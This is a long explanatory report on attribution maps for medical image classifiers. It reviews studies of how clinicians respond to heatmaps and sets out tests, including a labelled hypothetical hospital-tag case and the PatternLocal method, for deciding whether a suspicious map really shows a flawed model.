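Training that penalises a network's attributions may also change the scores from the attribution method it uses without changing much else about the network. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) compared the scores of several attribution methods on text models before and after training with human explanations. The scores changed for the method used in training, but the other methods mostly ranked the words much as before. A developer who checks the repair with the same method he used to make it could therefore see a large improvement that other methods would not show.

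More recent results are more encouraging. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) introduced ALIGN, which learns its masks during training instead of taking them from experts. The researchers trained networks on one collection of photographs and tested them on others without retraining. ALIGN was more accurate than the alternatives in most combinations. When trained on the LabelMe collection and tested on Caltech101, it reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the next best method. The researchers credit the alignment between the maps and the learned masks, but the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this, because learning a mask also changes the training in other ways.

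*Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) applies a related idea to transformers, a newer type of network, by guiding which parts of a chest X-ray they attend to. Its stated aim is to make the networks more robust and easier to interpret, and the researchers plan to test the method on larger datasets.

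## What people decide when they are shown a map

A suspicious-looking map of a sound model causes a false alarm only if someone concludes from it that the model is flawed. Few experiments directly measure whether people draw that conclusion. Most test whether explanations help people follow a model's good advice and resist its bad advice on single cases. A doctor who overrules a model about one patient may still be willing to use it for the next.

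### Rating a classifier for deployment

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, but 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. Some of the classifiers were sound and others relied on an artefact. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible artefacts.

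Participants saw the predictions alone or with one kind of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
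| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the wolf and husky test, this experiment included sound models, so it could reveal false alarms. The maps do not seem to have caused many. The sound model's median rating with maps was 4 in both groups. Among participants who had received the warning, those who saw only predictions gave it a median rating of 3, so the maps may even have reassured people.

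The maps were less useful for catching the flawed model. They lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants did not clearly reject it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected a flawed model only when they had both the warning and the concept scores.

The sound model's ratings are only partly reassuring. The median could be 4 even if a third of the participants rated the model 1 or 2. The paper also does not report whether participants saw the sound model's maps for pictures that contained an artefact. The False Alarm Measure applies only to those pictures, and a map of a clean picture has no artefact to mark. Finally, people can judge what is relevant more easily in a picture of a dog than in an X-ray.

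### Correct advice with a poor map

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the radiologist's situation. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time.

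The X-rays came in four sets of 20. One set had no explanations, one had Grad-CAM maps, one had short written explanations, and one had both. Participants believed that a different AI model had made the predictions for each set, but the same classifier made them all.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a map that accurately shows a sound model using tissue the radiologists consider irrelevant would get a low rating. The poorly rated maps therefore include the kind that could cause a false alarm. Kayser and colleagues call a poor explanation for correct advice "confusing" and a good explanation for wrong advice "misleading".

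When the map and the advice differed in quality in one of these two ways, participants were 4.9% less accurate than they were without an explanation. That figure combines two mistakes, rejecting correct advice because of a poor map and accepting wrong advice because of a good one, so it does not measure wrongful rejection alone.

Another comparison isolates the first mistake. When the advice was correct but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6% more accurate with written explanations than with maps. The only way to be wrong about correct advice is to reject it, so participants rejected good advice more often after a poor map than after a poor text. This does not show that they would have done better with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues also point out that the radiologists' ratings are not directly comparable between maps and texts.

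Poor maps had a benefit too, because they helped participants notice when the advice was wrong.

After the experiment, participants estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the form of an explanation can make people underrate a model. A clinic that asked its staff to choose between the two would probably have rejected the one with maps for no good reason. However, the written explanations may have raised participants' opinion of one model more than the maps lowered their opinion of the other. When participants ranked the four models, the one with maps and the one with no explanation ranked lowest, with similar average ranks of 3.11 and 2.98.

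### Trials in which explanations made little difference

The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, reported on a larger randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some saw AI predictions alone, and others saw them with image-based explanations. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model and from one with a deliberate systematic bias.

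| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% accuracy that clinicians achieved without AI. Clinicians who saw explanations gained slightly more from the standard model than those who did not, although the difference is well within the margin of error. They should have gained less if the explanations had often led them to reject good predictions. The explanations also did little to protect clinicians from the biased model, and the improvement of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that an explanation can help only if the clinician understands what it means.

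These averages could conceal some false alarms, because a plausible map may persuade one clinician to accept a correct prediction while an odd map leads another to reject one, and the two would cancel out. To check, a researcher would need to separate correct predictions with plausible maps from those with odd ones, as Kayser and colleagues did.

A smaller experiment had a similar result to the trial. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% of the time with AI predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. They worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

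*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found less favourable results for heatmaps. Physicians made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. They made the fewest with a box around the finding and a written report, but even then 32% of their diagnoses were false. Across all the methods, about half trusted the AI's wrong diagnoses. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so the ranking may partly reflect which X-rays were paired with which explanation.

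### Explanations as a reason to agree

Several experiments suggest that people treat an explanation mainly as a reason to accept an AI's advice. For the most detailed, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

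Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one type of explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the answer, which is an attribution map for text. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words, so the highlighting did not improve accuracy.

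The totals were similar because, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They agreed with it more in both cases. For a sound model, this is the opposite of a false alarm, because the explanation makes people less likely to reject its advice.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with highlighted words than with confidence scores alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's errors on this task, so participants learned to rely on it less.

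The workers' own accounts help explain why odd highlighting did not cause more rejections. In a sample the researchers analysed, only 17 people (5%) mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while more used the highlighting to read faster. One of the 17 wrote that the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points, which "made me cautious". The radiologist in the mammography example reacts the same way. However, online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake, and Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts making medical decisions.

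Two medical studies found something similar with other kinds of explanation. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024), 220 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. They trusted local explanations more than global ones, whether or not the advice was correct.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with advice from a language model. Some of the advice came with a supporting citation. The percentages below are for questions on which the physician and the model disagreed.

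| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Without a citation, physicians rejected about two-thirds of the advice that would have fixed their mistakes. A missing or unconvincing justification may therefore make a good model much less useful. But the answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, such as how plausible they sounded, and a citation is easier to interpret than a heatmap.

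The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians given explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, so explanations don't always push people towards indiscriminate agreement. Experience may also affect how people respond to explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease diagnosis in which people without medical training believed a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, but primary care doctors were not misled by incorrect assistance.

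### Rejecting good advice for other reasons

Doctors often reject correct advice from an AI, and the map is not always the reason. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

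The dermatologists therefore corrected 139 mistakes and made 82 new ones, a net gain of 57 correct answers. If they had always accepted the AI's answer in these cases, the net gain would have been 815. Their caution was reasonable for each patient, but across all the cases it lost them most of the possible gain.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that endoscopists looking for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet, also disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases, and that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The researchers suggest that explanations might reduce this reluctance.

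Neither set of figures isolates the effect of an explanation. They do show that many of the rejections would have happened without a map, so a researcher testing whether maps cause rejections needs a comparison group that isn't shown one.

Doctors' opinions of maps cannot replace such a comparison. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered the heatmap essential, and one said it boosted his confidence. But stated trust and behaviour can differ. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

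### Models dropped because of an explanation

There is a strong argument that such rejections could happen, but none of these studies documents a hospital or developer that dropped an accurate medical model because of its attribution map. The mammography example from Haufe and colleagues is hypothetical.

A lack of published cases is weak evidence that misread maps do not lead teams to reject good models. Developers seldom publish the models they discard, and a team that drops a model over a suspicious map will usually think it has caught a flaw.

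*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the closest well-known case, though it involved no attribution map. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

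Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned this pattern, decided that the network was too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression instead.

The decision was defensible because of how hospitals would have used the model. It predicted deaths well as long as patients with asthma received intensive care. If a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, some of those patients would have lost the care that made their risk low, and the association between asthma and low risk would have broken down. The researchers therefore had a specific reason to expect the model to fail, which a suspicious map alone does not provide.

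An attribution map might not have revealed the problem. Doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia, so a high score for it would have looked reasonable unless the map also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

The researchers still gave up accuracy, because the network predicted deaths better than logistic regression did. They could see and correct the weight that logistic regression gave to asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the network had learned. Measuring how patients with asthma fared without intensive care would have meant withholding it from some of them.

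## Tests to run before rejecting a model

A developer whose only evidence against a model is a suspicious map can use five tests to look for a specific reason to expect the model to fail, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study. The tests that take the least work come first because they sometimes make the others unnecessary.

### Check the map before the model

A developer can check whether a mark comes from the attribution method or the network by computing a second map with a different method. If the second map lacks the mark, the developer should give the mark little weight until another test confirms it. The two methods may disagree for a known reason, such as the averaging in Grad-CAM that HiResCAM avoids.

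Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods may all be responding to the same sharp edges. In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues used singular value decomposition to extract the pattern that explained most of the variation among the maps of all watermarked pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for all five methods, whatever the training data. It was equally clear when the researchers replaced the maps with the output of an edge filter or with the pictures themselves.

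The developer should also choose the methods before seeing any maps. Haufe and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the inconsistency between methods to give whatever explanation it likes.

Another check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the mark remains, it does not depend on anything the network learned, so the original map is not evidence against the model. The model may still rely on a feature that the method would have marked anyway. If the mark disappears, it depends on training, but the network may have learned a useful correction instead of a shortcut.

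### Compare the feature with the target

The developer can next test the marked feature without the model, by counting how often the target occurs with and without the feature. For example, he can compare how often pneumonia appears in tagged and untagged X-rays. If the feature is more complicated than a tag, he can cut the marked patch out of every image and train a small model on the patches alone. A suppressor by itself predicts the target no better than chance, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new patches means the feature is not a pure suppressor.

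The test can miss a weak association when the sample is small. If 22% of 500 tagged X-rays and 18% of 500 untagged X-rays show pneumonia, the difference could easily be due to chance. The test can also miss features that are informative only in combination, such as the T and L shapes in the artificial images.

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) showed in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* that researchers can learn more by also asking whether the best possible model needs the feature. The table gives their conclusions for experiments in which researchers present stimuli in random order and record the brain's response.

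| | Associated with the stimulus on its own | Not associated with the stimulus on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **The best joint model needs the feature** | An effect of the stimulus | Not an effect, but provides context for reading another feature |
| **The best joint model does not need the feature** | An indirect effect, which reaches the feature through others in the model | Neither an effect nor useful context |

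Features that provide context are suppressors. Other neuroscientists had called them confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues reject that name because it suggests that they make other features impossible to interpret. The name could also lead a developer to delete them.

Their own experiment gives an example of an indirect effect. They recorded EEG from 18 men who either rested or planned to reach for a target. Rhythms in two higher brain areas, the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, differed between the two conditions. The researchers concluded that these areas responded only because other brain processes influenced them.

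The conclusion in the top left cell depends on the random order, which ensures that nothing else causes both the stimulus and the brain activity. Researchers cannot randomise a response that follows brain activity, such as a movement. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that, in that case, a feature in the top left cell may be a cause of the response or only share a hidden cause with it.

Hospital data have the same problem, because nobody assigns pneumonia at random. A cloudy patch that pneumonia causes in the lung belongs in the top left cell, but a tag used by a hospital with many pneumonia patients may also fall there. The developer therefore cannot use association alone to tell a confounded feature from a genuine sign of disease, and has to find out how the feature got into the image.

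The table is also valid only if features connected by a causal route are always related, which is not true of features that matter only in combination. It describes the best possible model, but the developer's network may ignore a useful feature or respond to a useless one.

### Add or remove the feature

Editing images shows whether this network responds to the feature. The developer pastes the tag onto images that lack it, erases it from images that have it, and counts the changed predictions, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for their spurious score. He should also record how much the output scores change, because the network can respond to the tag without changing its prediction.

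Anyone testing whether a model relies on a label in an image needs a comparison, such as a meaningless label of the same size in the same place. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked pictures, so a changed prediction may only be a reaction to something unfamiliar.

If the edits leave the output unchanged, the tag is not influencing those predictions. If the output changes, the network uses the tag, but the developer still does not know why. An edited image may also combine things that never occur together, such as one hospital's tag and another hospital's scanner. A sound network that uses the tag to correct for the scanner will make mistakes on such images.

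### Retrain without the feature

The developer can cover the tag in every image, train a new network and compare its accuracy with the original's. The difference on held-out images shows how much removing the tag reduces accuracy under current conditions. He should train several networks of each kind, because accuracy varies somewhat between training runs.

A drop in accuracy does not show that the original network was flawed, because removing either a shortcut or a suppressor can cause one.

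If accuracy stays the same, the tag may have been useless, or the new network may have found a substitute. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a network can learn the same shortcut even with the tag covered.

### Test where the association is absent or reversed

The last test measures the harm that rejection is meant to prevent. The developer runs the model on images in which the tag is unrelated to the disease or, for a stricter test, more common among healthy patients. This kind of test exposed the shortcut in the watermark study.

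Testing on images from other hospitals can also reveal unsuspected faults. But other hospitals have different patients, scanners and ways of labelling images, so a low score there does not prove that the tag is the cause. Testing the original and the retrained network on the same images helps to isolate the tag's effect. If the original does better than the retrained network on images from the home hospital but worse on images from other hospitals, the tag is a likely cause.

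### A constructed case: the hospital tag

This example is hypothetical, and its figures are calculated, not measured. A network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, half from North hospital and half from South hospital. Only North puts a tag on its X-rays, and the network's attribution map highlights the tag.

The network measures how cloudy the lungs are. This reading averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in patients with pneumonia, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The network reports pneumonia when it puts the probability above 50%. There are three versions of the case:

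- **Shortcut:** 36% of North's patients and 4% of South's have pneumonia, so the network raises its estimate when it detects the tag.
- **Suppressor:** 20% of patients have pneumonia at both hospitals, but North's scanner adds 1.5 to every reading. The network uses the tag to subtract the 1.5.
- **Method artefact:** 20% of patients have pneumonia at both hospitals, and the scanners are identical. The network ignores the tag, but the attribution method marks it because it is bright and has sharp edges.

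The results for the network with random weights are assumed, and the other figures follow from the description.

| Test | Shortcut | Suppressor | Method artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on the map after randomising the weights | Faint | Faint | As bright as before |
| Pneumonia rate with and without the tag | 36% and 4% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| South's predictions that change when the developer adds the tag | 11% | 14% | 0% |
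| AUROC on held-out images: original and retrained network | 0.95 and 0.92 | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| AUROC where tag and pneumonia are unrelated: original and retrained network | 0.88 and 0.92 | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Decision | Use the retrained network | Keep the original and monitor North's scanner | Keep the original and disregard the map |

A developer who stopped after editing and retraining would probably reject the wrong network. Adding the tag changes more predictions in the suppressor version than in the shortcut version, and retraining without the tag reduces accuracy more. The developer can tell the two versions apart using the pneumonia rates and the final test.

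The direction of the changes is also an unreliable guide. Adding the tag changes predictions from "healthy" to "pneumonia" in the shortcut version and does the reverse in the suppressor version. But if North's scanner had lowered the readings instead of raising them, adding the tag would have shifted both networks' predictions towards "pneumonia".

Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as sound if its spurious score was below 0.1, and the shortcut network scores only 0.11. Yet its AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.88 when the association disappears. A shortcut can therefore matter even when only a modest number of predictions change.

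In the final test, the developer needs to count missed cases as well as calculate the AUROC, because the AUROC alone can also mislead. Suppose the developer tries the shortcut network at a third hospital, where 20% of patients have pneumonia and nobody uses tags. Its AUROC is 0.92, the same as the retrained network's, because the missing tag lowers every patient's estimate without changing how the patients rank. But with these lower estimates, the shortcut network detects only 28% of the pneumonia cases, compared with 62% for the retrained network.

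These decisions also depend on where the clinic will use the network. If the clinic will use it only at North and South, and their pneumonia rates are stable, the shortcut network predicts better than its replacement. The suppressor network is sound as long as North keeps its scanner. If North bought the same scanner as South and kept the tag, the network would still subtract 1.5, and its AUROC would fall to 0.87.

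### PatternLocal and PatternGAM

An attribution method that uses the training data can help to separate suppressors from other marked features. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, extends the activation pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. It works in three steps:

1. LIME or a similar method fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour around one input. The surrogate has weights w.
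2. PatternLocal calculates the surrogate's output ỹ = wᵀx for real training examples x, giving more weight to those closest to the input.
3. It regresses the features on this output, which gives the scores a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ). The penalty λ keeps the scores stable when there are few examples nearby.

If a feature only cancels noise in the surrogate's output, it should not vary with that output, so its score should be close to zero. Gjølbye and colleagues base the scores on the surrogate's output instead of the true label because scores based on the label would describe the task and not the network.

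They demonstrate this with the three-variable example from the discussion of brain imaging, in which s₁ and s₂ are signals and d is a disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

For a patient with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the surrogate's weights are proportional to 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so LIME would give the suppressor x₃ a high score. Applied to the training examples, the surrogate's output is

0.5(s₁ + d) + 2(s₂ − d) + 1.5d = 0.5s₁ + 2s₂

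The disturbance cancels out, so the output has no covariance with x₃, and x₃ gets a score of zero. The scores of x₁ and x₂ stay in the ratio 0.5 to 2.

This derivation assumes that features vary together near the patient exactly as they do in the whole dataset, which is approximately true only if the neighbourhood is wide. If a bell-shaped weighting is only as wide as the standard deviation of each signal, which is 1, and d also has a variance of 1, then x₃ gets two-thirds of the score of x₁ for the same patient. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores become proportional to the surrogate's weights, and the suppressor is as prominent as it was with LIME. In the researchers' simulation, the score of x₃ was almost zero.

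On the artificial images with T and L shapes, PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on the combination problem and on most of the moving shapes. When the moving shapes had smoothed noise, edge filters did as well or better. In another experiment on the combination problem, gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise made the other methods worse but had little effect on PatternLocal.

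The results for artificial brain lesions are mixed. The table shows two kinds of error, both zero for a perfect map. The distance error measures how far the importance marked on the map would have to move to match the lesions.

| Method | Distance error, all marks | Importance outside the lesions, all marks | Distance error, marks above 0.9 | Importance outside the lesions, marks above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
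| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

On complete maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that counting only the strongest marks is more realistic. With this method, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error, but 83% of the importance in those marks was outside the lesions. Integrated gradients averaged 54%, but its results varied greatly between images.

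The researchers tuned PatternLocal and several of the other methods by comparing their maps with the correct ones on a separate set of images. Hospitals seldom have correct maps to compare against, so PatternLocal may do worse in practice. The researchers also tried PatternLocal on EEG recordings of people imagining movements and considered the explanations physiologically plausible.

PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input it explains. A clinic may be unable to use the method if it bought the network without its training data or if privacy rules restrict access to that data. Even with good data, PatternLocal cannot distinguish a confounded tag from a sign of disease, because both vary with the network's output.

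PatternGAM does a similar job for additive models. It measures how strongly each feature's curve varies with the model's total output, then rescales the curve to show how the feature relates to the target on its own. Clark and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. They found features that did not predict death but improved the model, features that predicted death only when considered alone, and features that were somewhat informative but that the model used in the opposite direction. A doctor might take a reversed curve for an error, though it may be a useful correction.

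### Should external validation decide?

Some researchers would give maps little or no weight in the decision. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same source as its training data, and external validation uses cases from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

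Their argument is strong because validation measures errors on patients, whereas a map requires someone to guess whether a mark will lead to errors. External validation can also show that a model fails even when nobody knows why. On this view, a map may suggest what to test but cannot be grounds for rejection. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, still supports using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws.

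Haufe and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the features on maps that meet the statistical association property as sensible starting points for many purposes, though not always as solutions.

The main objection is that suitable test data are often missing. In the shortcut version of the constructed case, 1,000 X-rays would include only 20 pneumonia patients from South. A test set with equal numbers from both hospitals and a 20% pneumonia rate in each could contain at most 200 images. That is probably too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.88 from one of 0.92 with confidence.

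External data can also have the same flaw as the training data, as with the network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. If a map marked the tubes, the developer would know to test the network on patients with collapsed lungs who do not have a tube yet.

Lack of data is a good reason to postpone using a model, but it does not make a suspicious map stronger evidence of a flaw. In the meantime, the developer can run the model on a new hospital's patients without showing the predictions to their doctors, and compare them with the final diagnoses.
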